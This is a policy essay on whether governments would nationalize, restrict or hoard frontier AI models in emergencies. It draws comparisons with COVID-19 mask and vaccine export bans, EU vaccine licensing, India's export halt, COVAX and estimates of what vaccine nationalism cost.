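# Would governments nationalize or hoard frontier AI in a crisis?

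## Frontier AI, state control and hoarding: the basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Normally, each developer decides who may use its models and at what price.

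In an emergency, a government could take over the company's decision about which people, firms and countries get to use its strongest models. Suppose a cyberattack is spreading through hospitals and power grids in several countries, and one developer's model is the best tool for finding and repairing the weak points. The developer has customers all over the world and too little computing power to serve everyone who needs the model. Left alone, it might serve whoever pays most. Its home government could instead order it to serve that country's hospitals first, forbid it to serve foreigners, or take the company over.

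Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Hoarding means that a government keeps a good or capability for its own country during an emergency instead of leaving it to ordinary market sale. A government can do either without the other. It can hoard a model whose developer stays privately owned, and it could own a developer outright and still let it sell worldwide.

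### How developers make and serve a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. The developer first collects and cleans enormous amounts of text, images and other data. The model, a network of simple units joined by connections, then processes this data in pre-training. When it makes an error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

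Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that record the strengths of all those connections. The weights are computer files, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. This computing power is usually called compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A finished model still needs compute each time someone uses it, and newer models need more per question because they work through intermediate steps before answering. So a developer can run out of capacity to serve a model long after training ends.

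Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Frontier developers in the United States mostly keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell remote access. Questions from an app, or from a customer's software through a programming interface, go to a data centre where the model runs, and only the answers come back. The developer can therefore end access for one customer or for all of them within hours. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). At 12:25 am, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reported that the company was switching both models off for everyone.

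A government cannot do anything comparable with an open-weight model. It can stop the developer from publishing the next version, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as one of the main difficulties of managing open-weight models.

A government that wants to cut off or redirect a frontier model can go to the developer, but also to the company that rents it chips. Most frontier developers rent the chips on which they train and serve their models, largely from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

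### Where the developers and the compute are

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States, and their closest rivals are in China. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call these two countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The terms are useful for distinguishing countries that can impose restrictions from those that can only be subject to them.

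China is some months behind the United States in frontier AI, and how many depends on the measure. The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, but it compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones rather than one country with the other.

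A few months can matter a good deal in an emergency. In July 2026 British and American government testers measured how well Kimi K3, then a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could turn 41 recent flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so for about twenty of the 41 flaws. A country that lost access to the American models and fell back on the best downloadable one would have had a noticeably less capable model for this kind of work.

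Compute is even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, for a combined 82%. Woodward and Rogoyski give a combined figure of about 90%, but for the compute the two countries control rather than the compute on their soil. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That omission may be large, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would make up roughly a third of all China's compute. Location and ownership both matter in a crisis, because a government can physically seize only what is on its territory but can give orders to its own companies about data centres they run abroad.

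### Four instruments

A government that wants to decide who gets a frontier model has four main instruments.

A priority order requires a supplier to fill the government's order before its other orders. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes such orders, known in American law as rated orders. The US government threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. A priority order could require an AI developer to run the armed forces' requests before those of other customers. An allocation order goes further and specifies who receives a scarce good or service, and on what conditions.

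An export restriction bans sales abroad or requires a licence for them. For masks or machine parts, it applies at the border. For AI, it can cover chips, weights or, since the June 2026 directive, the use of a model that never leaves an American data centre. It can also apply to people inside the country, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export".

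Reserved supply means that a government contracts to buy future output before others can, without compelling the seller. Sometimes it uses an advance purchase agreement, signed before the product exists or is approved. For AI, the natural counterpart is a contract for data-centre capacity or early use of the next model. The United States already has a mild version in a June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary process for developers to give federal agencies access to new models up to 30 days before release. This early access takes nothing from other customers unless the government also delays the release.

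Takeover is nationalization in the strict sense. The state acquires the company, or only the assets it needs, which for a frontier developer would be the model weights, the staff contracts and any compute the company owns. The state may also buy part of the company. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI developers, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

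Governments can use the same instrument for different reasons. They may act because there is too little of something for everybody, or because it is dangerous in the wrong hands. A priority order makes sense mainly under shortage, since nobody needs to go first when there is capacity for all. An export restriction fits either case. Officials who restrict a model because their own hospitals are waiting for capacity should relent once the shortage ends, but officials who fear the model would have no reason to stop then, and they might well restrict it at home too.

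### Control without ownership

In June 2026, days after the order to Anthropic, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, only approved partners could use the model at first, while federal agencies tested its security. OpenAI remained a private company and no shares changed hands, but for a time the government had a say in who could use one of the strongest models in the world.

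The Cairo Review argues that cases like this are the ones to watch, and that the word "nationalization" obscures the real issues: who has custody of the system, who may release it, who gets access, and who has the last word. Formal seizure is then the far end of a scale of state control. Movement along that scale is commonly called soft nationalization, meaning that the state gains more control over a company's decisions through law, contracts and pressure, without a change of owner. This seems right as far as it goes, although the term can be stretched until any regulated company counts as half nationalized. Nobody calls a bank a state bank just because it must satisfy its supervisors every day. The GPT-5.6 case is different because the government's request determined which customers could have the product.

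### What counts as a crisis

Five kinds of emergency could lead a government to reach for these instruments.

War is the most familiar kind of crisis. Armed forces that use AI models to plan and fight will want a supply that no company can interrupt, and courts may give that interest some weight. In April 2026 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on military use. In a passage Fried quotes, the court cited the government's interest in how it "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

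The second kind of crisis is a major cyber or biological incident. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The evidence on biological weapons is about precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. After either kind of attack, a government would face competing pressures to get the best models to its defenders and to keep them from whoever might strike next.

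A sudden jump in AI capability could cause a crisis without an attack or visible damage. People worry most about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in November that some people expect it as soon as the summer of 2027. Such a crisis might begin with only a test result inside one company, and officials could learn of it late because outsiders see little of the systems that developers use only internally.

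A compute shortage could follow from a blockade, a trade war or a disaster in Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Epoch AI modelled a shock to Taiwan and a break in trade, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. According to Epoch AI, top developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so a government could currently get chips by diverting them from other users. The developers' share could grow much larger within a few years, which would leave fewer chips to divert.

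The financial failure of a developer differs from the other crises because a state might step in when the company is weak, even if its model is neither scarce nor dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the industry commercially fragile because it borrows far more than it earns, although they expect that a buyer would probably take over any developer that failed. Hashim and colleagues reported that Anthropic's record stock-market listing in November 2026 did not calm investors. Whether the state should rescue or seize a failing developer is already disputed. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, rejects any rescue and wants the government to expropriate the AI companies.

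The Cairo Review names four triggers that could bring Washington closer to a takeover: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a training run or release that regulators discover too late, military dependence, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The list omits shortage and bankruptcy. That may be an oversight, or it may reflect how American officials have come to think about AI, as a hazard and a weapon much more than as a scarce supply.

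### Why the pandemic is the usual comparison

The best-known precedent, however, involved a shortage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments wanted the same life-saving technology in the same months, and only a few places could make it. Critics coined or revived the phrase "vaccine nationalism" for governments securing vaccine for their own populations first, at the expense of other countries. Morris (2021) uses it more broadly, for the impulse to restrict international medical trade for the benefit of people at home.

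Woodward and Rogoyski cite two other precedents. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export, and the world came to rely on an American satellite navigation signal that Washington could withhold. These cases bear on danger and dependence but not on scarcity, since a satellite signal does not run out when more people use it. A frontier model is like encryption software in that its weights are easy to copy, but like the vaccine in that serving it to millions of people takes up limited computing capacity. The pandemic is also a useful precedent because dozens of governments faced the same choice under the same pressure, so their decisions can be compared.

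## Export bans on masks and vaccines in 2020 and 2021

China was the world's largest producer of masks, gowns and other protective equipment when the coronavirus appeared there. In early January 2020 its government reserved supply for domestic use and greatly increased its purchases abroad, according to *Learning from trade policy responses in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Fiorini and Yildirim, 2020). Both steps left less for other countries. As the virus spread, other governments banned exports, requisitioned supplies at home, or did both.

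### How a ban spreads

An export ban passes a shortage on to other countries. Suppose country A sells 50 million masks a month to country B, and B sells 20 million a month to country C. If A has an outbreak and stops exporting, B loses 50 million masks a month and can recover 20 million by stopping its own exports. C exports no masks, so it can't offset its loss this way. Each month, A has 50 million more masks than before, B has 30 million fewer and C has 20 million fewer. The total supply is unchanged, and B's ban is sensible from its government's point of view.

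Export bans also spread through prices. The World Trade Organization secretariat's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (April 2020) explains that a ban by a large exporter cuts world supply and raises the world price. Producers elsewhere then have more reason to sell abroad, and their governments feel compelled to restrict exports as well to keep domestic prices down. Prices climb further, which defeats the purpose of the bans.

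A government may also restrict exports before it has lost any supplies. Simon Evenett, an economist who runs the monitoring project Global Trade Alert, noted in March 2020 that governments respond to the steps of others, "real or perceived" (Evenett (2020), in *Tackling Coronavirus*). A rumour that a neighbour is about to ban exports can therefore lead a government to impose its own ban.

Export restrictions spread quickly in spring 2020. By 11 March, Evenett had found 24 governments that had banned or limited exports of medical goods since the start of the year. Ten days later the count was 54 (Evenett 2020, *Tackling COVID-19 Together*). On 23 April the WTO counted 80 countries and customs territories with restrictions, or 54 if the EU is counted once, though its figure includes restrictions on food and a few other goods. Face and eye protection was the most heavily restricted category,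 followed by protective garments and disinfectants.

Some of these curbs were hard to see from outside. Evenett describes governments that threatened to revoke producers' operating licences if they kept exporting, and others that made producers sell all their output to a state agency that exported none of it. Governments could also stop goods already on their way. Police in Malawi, which had banned mask exports, impounded face masks at an airport in March 2020, according to a press report listed in a House of Commons of Canada (2021) document.

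Trade law did little to slow these bans. WTO rules generally prohibit export bans but allow temporary ones "to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of essential products, and shortages in a pandemic easily qualify. Members are also supposed to report such measures, but by 23 April 2020 only 13 had done so, counting the EU as one.

Countries that did not make the goods themselves had the most to lose. In 2018 only 25 countries exported more than $10 million worth of ventilators, and none was in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia. Evenett also points to diplomatic damage. When the EU began to require permits for exports of protective equipment, Serbia's president reacted furiously, asked China for supplies and began calling Xi Jinping a "friend and brother".

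### What the bans did to the countries that imposed them

None of this shows whether a ban at least helps the country that imposes it. Grassia, Schiavo and colleagues (2020) tried to find out by simulating world trade in *(Unintended) Consequences of export restrictions on medical goods during the Covid-19 pandemic*.

The study used the value of trade between each pair of 148 countries in 2018 for 32 medical products in six groups, including test kits, protective garments and disinfectants. It added the export bans that Global Trade Alert had recorded between 1 January and 30 April 2020, but left out milder restrictions such as licensing. It treated the countries as points in a network and the trade flows as links between them.

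The simulation then runs in steps:

1. The countries with bans stop the exports that their bans cover.
2. Each of their customers is short by the amount it used to import from them.
3. A customer that is short cuts its own exports by the same amount, or to zero if it exports less than that.
4. Its customers are now short in turn, and the process repeats until no country that is short has any exports left to cut.

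At step 3, poorer customers bear more of the cut because richer ones can outbid them. If a country has *n* customers, a customer with a fraction *g* of their combined GDP bears a share (1 − *g*)/(*n* − 1) of the cut. With three customers that have 80%, 15% and 5% of the combined GDP, the richest bears 10% of the cut, the middle one 42.5% and the poorest 47.5%.

At the end, a country's net shortfall is the imports it lost minus the goods its own ban kept at home. A negative shortfall means the country has more than before.

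Only the United Kingdom and Belgium, which together had about 10% of the world market, banned exports of test kits. In the simulation, their bans cut test kit imports by 75% or more in 79 countries, home to 29% of the world's population, and 62 of those countries could no longer import from any of their usual sources. Another 37 countries lost at least a quarter of their imports.

Protective garments had the most export bans of any product group. Of the 28 countries that banned exports, 18 ended up with fewer garments than if nobody had imposed a ban. Most of the 28 had little to withhold, since 22 imported more garments than they exported. American exports were worth about a tenth of American imports, so keeping them at home could not make up for what other countries stopped sending.

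Grassia and colleagues then changed one country's behaviour at a time. In one set of runs, a single country banned exports and no other country did. In another, a single country dropped its ban while the rest kept theirs. The table gives the results for six of the 28 countries, as a percentage of each country's 2018 imports of protective garments.

| Country | Exports as a share of imports | All 28 ban | Only this country bans | All ban except this country |
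|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 11.6% short | 5.7% extra | 11.6% short |
| Russia | 10% | 28.3% short | 5.9% extra | 28.5% short |
| South Korea | 35% | 13.1% short | 25.8% extra | 13.2% short |
| France | 45% | 0.6% extra | 37.9% extra | no change |
| Germany | 67% | 23.4% extra | 51.2% extra | no change |
| India | 209% | 114.6% extra | 114.6% extra | no change |

Each of the 28 countries gained when it was the only one to ban exports. When the others had bans in place, countries already short of supplies lost almost nothing by not imposing their own. Grassia and colleagues conclude that governments have very little economic reason to join in such bans.

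In the simulation, "refraining" means only that a country has no blanket export ban. At step 3, any country that is short of a product still cuts its exports. Even without a ban, the United States stops exporting garments because it needs them at home. Countries such as Germany and India also give up a surplus when they refrain, although they end up no worse off than before the pandemic.

The same numbers can be read more pessimistically. In the table, whatever the others do, a country is never worse off for banning exports, and it is better off if the others stay open. Governments that looked only at these numbers would all ban exports, and 18 of the 28 would lose as a result. But the simulation leaves out retaliation, and a government that expects a ban to provoke others has a reason to hold back.

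Bans also raised the import price of protective garments by an average of 7.5% in countries without a ban, and by up to 11% in countries that had shortages despite their own ban. The price fell in the 10 countries that gained from the bans. In Vietnam and Thailand, which export more than eight times as much as they import, the domestic surplus was large enough to drive foreign garments out of the market.

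Grassia and colleagues held demand and production at their 2018 levels and ignored the cross-border supply chains behind the finished goods. They argue that including a surge in demand and broken supply chains would only make bans look worse, and that production could not rise much in a few months. They are probably right about supply chains. ECDPM's *Trade & COVID-19* points out that many makers of protective equipment buy materials from several countries, so a ban elsewhere can stop a factory at home.

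The other two omissions are less clear-cut. A mask is worth more in a country at the peak of its outbreak than in one with few cases, and a simulation that counts only the value of goods leaves out this benefit of a ban. Bans also affect production, but Evenett argues that they discourage it, because a firm shut out of foreign markets has less reason to build new capacity. Grassia and colleagues also assume that no importer can find a new supplier, which must exaggerate the losses, most obviously for the 62 countries cut off from test kits.

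Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of export restrictions on the global personal protective equipment trade network*, simulated an epidemic that spreads between 195 countries along airline routes. Demand for protective equipment rises wherever the epidemic arrives, to as much as three times the normal level. Each country starts with a small stock and serves its own people first. Production stays constant in the main runs, as it does in the work of Grassia and colleagues.

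With open trade, countries that could not meet their own needs first ran short of protective garments after 105 days on average. If every country restricted exports, these countries ran short after 22 days, often before they had a single case. Countries that made enough for themselves ran short later under these restrictions than with open trade. Grassia and colleagues also found that large producers gain from bans and most other countries lose, even with a surge in demand.

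In Ye and colleagues' simulations, nearly as many countries ran short when only the top 5% of exporters imposed restrictions as when all exporters did. When only the smaller half of exporters imposed them, slightly fewer countries ran short than under fully open trade, because these countries export very little and their stocks lasted until the disease arrived. Shortages also spread without bans. On day 100 of the simulation with open trade, 80 countries were short of garments, although the epidemic had reached only 26.

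### The EU licensing scheme for vaccines

Vaccines were in short supply almost as soon as they became available at the end of 2020. AstraZeneca had contracted to deliver 100 million doses to the EU in the first quarter of 2021, but in January it told the European Commission that it could supply at most 40 million. The EU had promised its citizens vaccine from factories on its own territory, and some of those factories were also filling orders from abroad.

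On 30 January 2021 the EU began requiring manufacturers to get a licence before exporting COVID-19 vaccines or their active ingredients. They applied to the member state where the factory stood. That state could refuse if the shipment threatened the EU's own purchase contracts, and the Commission had the final say. Exports to poorer countries needed no licence.

The only refusal came within weeks, after AstraZeneca asked Italy on 24 February for permission to send 250,700 doses to Australia. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Request for authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines filed by AstraZeneca* (2021) lists the government's reasons: Australia did not count as a vulnerable country under the regulation, the EU was short of vaccine while AstraZeneca was behind on its deliveries, and the shipment was large compared with what Italy had received. The Commission agreed, and AstraZeneca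 learned of the decision on 2 March. Italy had approved the company's earlier requests, which were for small research samples.

The Commission tightened the rules on 24 March. Officials now also had to consider whether the destination country allowed exports of its own vaccines and raw materials, and whether its epidemic was milder or its vaccination campaign further ahead than the EU's. The change was expected to affect the United Kingdom, which had no export ban but had sent no vaccine to the EU, according to EU Reporter's *'We are not seeking an outright ban' Šefčovič*. By 7 April member states had approved 531 requests for 80.1 million doses, with no new refusals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals*. By 12 October they had approved more than 2,700 requests, for 832 million doses to 57 destinations, and had still refused only one, according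 to *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

The figures don't prove that the scheme was harmless, because they leave out shipments that companies delayed or never sought permission for. Japan suggested early on that the scheme was disrupting its supply of the Pfizer vaccine, according to the International Bar Association's *Covid-19*. Japan then became the largest destination for vaccine from the EU, which approved 267.6 million doses for export there, so any disruption did not last.

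### India's halt

India had no licensing scheme of this kind. In January 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the country's biggest vaccine maker, said publicly that the government had banned vaccine exports. Officials denied it. In February he wrote that the company had instructions to put India's needs first and asked foreign governments to be patient.

In April 2021 a wave of infections hit India, and the government restricted vaccine exports until October. Bown (2023), in *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience During a Pandemic*, reports that the Serum Institute made more than 600 million doses during those months and exported none.

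The countries that went without vaccine were mostly poor. The Serum Institute had agreed to supply COVAX, an international programme that bought vaccine for many countries at once. Bown cites two announcements from 2020 that covered up to 200 million doses for low- and middle-income countries. This figure is a better guide to what those countries missed than the 600 million, much of which would have gone to Indians anyway. Neither figure measures the loss exactly, because some doses left India before April and some deliveries resumed after October.

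Bown thinks India may well have been right, on health grounds, to vaccinate its own people first, but he objects that its government confiscated doses that others had taken the risk of helping to fund. The government did not subsidise vaccine production until April 2021. The Serum Institute had expanded earlier with its own money and with funds that the Gates Foundation and an international vaccine coalition provided in exchange for doses for COVAX.

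### Why vaccine bans were rarer than mask bans

Few countries could ban vaccine exports, because few made vaccines. *The Covid-19 Vaccine Production Club* (Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues, 2021) counted 13 producers of COVID-19 vaccine, with the EU as one. Eighty countries and territories had restricted exports of masks and other goods in the spring of 2020, but most of them had no vaccine to withhold a year later. The 13 producers were also more restrained than one might have expected. As of early March 2021, none had a formal ban or quota on vaccine exports, and only the EU had a licensing scheme.

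Evenett and colleagues suggest that these countries depended on each other for supplies. They used regulatory filings to identify 20 products needed to make or distribute the vaccines. Between 2017 and 2019, before the pandemic, the 13 producers got 88.3% of their imports of key ingredients from one another, compared with 68% of their imports of all goods. A producer that blocked vaccine exports to another could therefore lose the materials for its own factories. Countries outside the group could not retaliate in this way.

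During a dispute with the United Kingdom in March 2021, the EU considered holding back vaccine from Britain. Pfizer's European factories relied on a chemical company in Yorkshire for lipids, the fatty molecules that enclose the active part of its vaccine. Cho reported in *Pfizer Urges EU Not to Block UK Vaccine Exports* that Pfizer had warned the Commission that Britain might respond by stopping the lipids. The industry association Vaccines Europe also warned of retaliation in *EU vaccine roll out* (2021). The EU did not block the shipments. Vaccine makers had a commercial interest in open borders, but the threat they described was real, and Bown judges that cutting off the shipments could have hurt both sides.

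Italy's refusal to export vaccines to Australia also fits, up to a point. Australia belonged to the club of 13, but it was one of three members that had not been major suppliers of vaccine materials to the EU before the pandemic, so the refusal put little of the EU's supply at risk.

Still, dependence on other countries had not stopped the mask bans. The 22 net importers that banned exports of protective garments did so even though they too were exposed to retaliation. One difference may be that a vaccine factory could depend on a handful of suppliers, and its owner could tell the government which ones. Masks came from many producers, so officials were less able to foresee which closed border would hurt them. The trade figures alone are inconclusive. In 2019, vaccine-producing countries supplied 70.2% of the EU's imports of vaccine materials, not much more than their 64.8% share of all its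 imports.

Evenett and colleagues did not expect the restraint to last. They rejected a comparison with nuclear deterrence because there were more than two parties and no sign that the others would jointly punish a country that restricted exports. They also worried about restrictions that nobody could verify. Turkey expected 10 million doses from China in December 2020, but only three million had reportedly arrived by January. A government in that position cannot easily tell a production problem from a hidden ban. If deliveries fall far enough, it may assume there is a ban and retaliate against a country that has not imposed one. Some governments had also secured priority in their contracts, which can have much the same effect as a ban.

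A few weeks later, India stopped exporting vaccines despite relying on foreign inputs, which suggests that such dependence isn't enough to prevent a ban. India depended on the club less than any other member did, but it still bought 76.4% of its imported key ingredients from the other members. The Serum Institute relied on several American suppliers and had been complaining since March that US priority orders were holding back their products. The United States did not retaliate against India's ban, and in late April it promised to send India vaccine components.

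India's export halt therefore counts against the idea that supply chains protect everyone, but it fits a narrower claim that Evenett and colleagues also made, that members of the club had no incentive to spare countries outside it. The halt fell largely on countries outside the club, which had no vaccine ingredients to withhold from the Serum Institute. The EU meanwhile exported more than half of the vaccines it produced, many of them to Japan, which had been among the EU's main suppliers for five of the 20 products.

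Leverage cannot be the whole explanation, however. The EU exempted poorer countries from vaccine export licensing, and the one shipment it refused was to Australia. If leverage alone had guided its decisions, it would have held back vaccine from poorer countries before refusing a shipment to another producer.

### How long the measures lasted

The EU's licensing scheme for protective equipment ran from March to May 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Its vaccine scheme was due to lapse on 31 March 2021, but the Commission extended it three times and it ended on 31 December, after eleven months. By late November the EU had exported more than 1.3 billion doses, according to the EEAS's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021). The Commission explained that production had sped up and exports were now less likely to threaten the EU's own supply.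 India's restrictions lasted about six months.

So the main vaccine measures ended within a year, and EU officials linked the end of theirs to better supply, as one would expect if scarcity was the reason for it. Food export restrictions have been slower to end. Five WTO members studied 251 of them from 2007 to 2012, when food prices rose sharply several times. The restrictions lasted 539 days on average, and 88 were still in place after the shortage had passed.

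## Vaccine nationalism: reserving supply for one's own citizens

Rich countries hoarded COVID-19 vaccines mostly without banning exports, by buying doses before the vaccines existed. When American and European regulators approved their first vaccines in December 2020, contracts already determined where most of the doses would go for months. The EU introduced export licences only after AstraZeneca had fallen behind on one of these contracts.

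Governments bought scarce drugs in the same way. In the summer of 2020 the United States bought nearly the whole supply of remdesivir, one of the first drugs that worked against COVID-19. Bollyky and Bown (2020) report in *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism* that most other countries, including Britain and the EU, then went without it for three months.

### How an advance purchase works

An advance purchase agreement buys a place in a queue. In 2020 a typical one went roughly like this:

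1. A government picked a vaccine that was still in trials and agreed with its maker on a number of doses, often with first access to them.
2. It paid some of the money at once. The company could then run trials and set up production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.
3. If the vaccine failed, the government usually lost that money. Governments that could afford it therefore signed contracts with several makers.
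4. If the vaccine worked, the company filled its orders as fast as it could make doses. Countries with a later contract, or none, had to wait.

In May 2020 the United Kingdom signed an £84 million deal with AstraZeneca for 100 million doses. The business secretary promised that if the vaccine worked, people in the UK would get it first. By August the country had reserved 340 million doses from several companies.

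| Buyer | Doses ordered | Doses per head |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2.6 billion from four makers | 5.8 |
| United Kingdom | 340 million by August 2020 | 5 |
| United States | 1.2 billion | 3.6 |
| All high-income countries | more than 7 billion | about 6 |

The American figure in Fredette's *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* (2025) covers only purchases from outside suppliers. Canada and Israel ordered enough doses to vaccinate their entire populations at least two and a half times, while Moldova and Albania, according to Fredette, had bought enough for 5% of their people.

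Most vaccines in development fail, so a government that wanted to be sure of one good vaccine had to order several, even if the orders added up to six doses per resident and it never planned to use them all. That explains the orders of 2020 better than it explains why governments still released few of their reserved doses after several vaccines had proved effective by mid-2021.

Contracts could also matter more than a factory's location. In 2021, a plant in South Africa was filling vials for Johnson & Johnson, and millions of its doses went to Europe and North America while African countries waited for their orders.

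Governments had behaved similarly in 2009, when a new strain of influenza, H1N1, killed as many as 284,000 people. Companies developed a vaccine within seven months, and wealthy countries bought almost all of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) appealed for donations. Bollyky and Bown write that nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, then agreed to share 10% of their vaccine, but only after securing enough for themselves.

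### COVAX

COVAX, the programme that India's export halt left short of vaccine, was the main attempt to share vaccines more fairly in this pandemic. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran it with the WHO and a fund for vaccine research. It grew out of an initiative that the leaders of France, the European Commission, the WHO and the Gates Foundation launched in April 2020.

COVAX pooled many countries' demand for vaccines. Richer members would pay in advance for the option to buy doses for their own people, and donors would pay for poorer members' doses. COVAX would sign contracts with many makers so that no member depended on a single vaccine. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the 20% of each member's population at highest risk. After that, countries would receive doses according to need. At two doses a person, the 20% target came to 0.4 doses per head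 of population, while high-income countries had ordered about six per head.

COVAX's money came late because rich governments paid for their own orders first. It had raised $2 billion by November 2020 and had pledges of $9.6 billion by June 2021. In April 2021 it still expected to have 1.4 billion doses by October and 2.2 billion by the end of the year, but it delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022.

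COVAX could not make companies sell to it. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX less than 2% of its supply. By November 2021, Moderna had delivered none of the 34 million doses it had promised. COVAX therefore relied on the Serum Institute for most of its early supply and had no substitute when India's exports stopped.

COVAX also offered rich countries little that they could not buy for themselves. Its selling point was insurance against backing the wrong vaccine, but a government that had contracts with five or six makers was already insured. Members could sign such contracts and remain in COVAX. The programme promised richer members enough vaccine for up to half of their population, with no delivery date, while their leaders wanted enough for everyone within months. The bioethicists Ferguson and Caplan (2020) point out in *Love thy neighbour?* that even joining COVAX was a way for countries to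 look after their own people.

By the end of June 2021, high-income countries had received 90% of the vaccine they needed for health workers and people over 65, while low-income countries had received 12%. A year after the rollout began, 72% of people in Western Europe were fully vaccinated, compared with 4% in Western Africa.

### The case for sharing

In the autumn of 2020, before any Western country had approved a vaccine, Bollyky and Bown compared vaccine nationalism to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. If two countries each make a vaccine, each protects its own people sooner by keeping its doses, whatever the other does, so both keep them. Yet both would be better off if both shared, because the pandemic would end sooner. Until it ended, rich countries would lose customers abroad and parts from factories under lockdown.

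Their remedy was an enforceable agreement. Countries would pay into a common fund that bought vaccine in advance and distributed it by medical need. Members would promise not to restrict exports to one another, and the agreement would take effect only if enough producing countries joined.

They thought that members would keep their promises because they would have to deal with one another repeatedly. Several vaccines would appear, and a country that withheld an early one might later need a better one from another country. Some countries without vaccine factories would also have leverage over producers, since several vaccines used a substance from the bark of a Chilean tree, which companies processed in Sweden. Most poor countries had no such leverage. Governments did not sign such an agreement in time, and WHO members adopted their Pandemic Agreement only in 2025.

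### What hoarding cost

The best-known economic estimate comes from RAND Europe, a research institute. Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism*, though the figures date from late 2020. They used a model of the world economy in which countries trade with and invest in one another. Where people have no vaccine, distancing holds down activity in five sectors: hospitality, recreation, retail and wholesale, transport, and health and social care. The loss then reaches other countries through trade. They compared each scenario with a world in which every country had vaccinated enough people to return to normal. RAND Europe's *COVID-19 and the cost of vaccine nationalism* gives the annual losses in billions of dollars of GDP:

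| Who has vaccine | World | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3,449 | 983 | 480 | 145 |
| Only the US, EU, UK, China, India and Russia | 1,232 | 311 | 127 | 41 |
| Those six and all other high-income countries | 292 | 76 | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone except low-income countries | 153 | 40 | 16 | 5 |

In the last case, high-income countries together with China, India and Russia would still lose $119 billion a year. Hafner and colleagues compared this with an Oxfam estimate that vaccinating the poorest countries would cost $25 billion, and concluded that each dollar spent would return about $4.80. Under other assumptions, the loss ranged from $49 billion to $230 billion.

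On these numbers, the EU would have gained even if it had paid the whole $25 billion itself, while the United States would have gained only if others had shared the bill. But the calculation assumes that money could buy more vaccine, which was not true in early 2021. Sending a dose to Kenya then meant that somebody in Germany had to wait for theirs, and the $4.80 return does not include the harm caused by that delay.

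The number of deaths caused by hoarding is harder to estimate. *Estimating the effect of cooperative versus uncooperative strategies of COVID-19 vaccine allocation*, which Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues at Northeastern University wrote at the request of the Gates Foundation, compares two ways of distributing 3 billion doses. In the uncooperative case, about 50 high-income countries took the first 2 billion doses, and the third billion went equally to the whole world. In the cooperative case, each country received doses in proportion to its population. To avoid guessing the future, the team modeled the first wave as if a single-dose vaccine had been available on 16 March 2020. The team estimated that with an 80% effective vaccine, the cooperative allocation would have prevented 61% of deaths by 1 September, compared with 33% for the uncooperative one. With a 65% effective vaccine, the figures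 were 57% and 30%.

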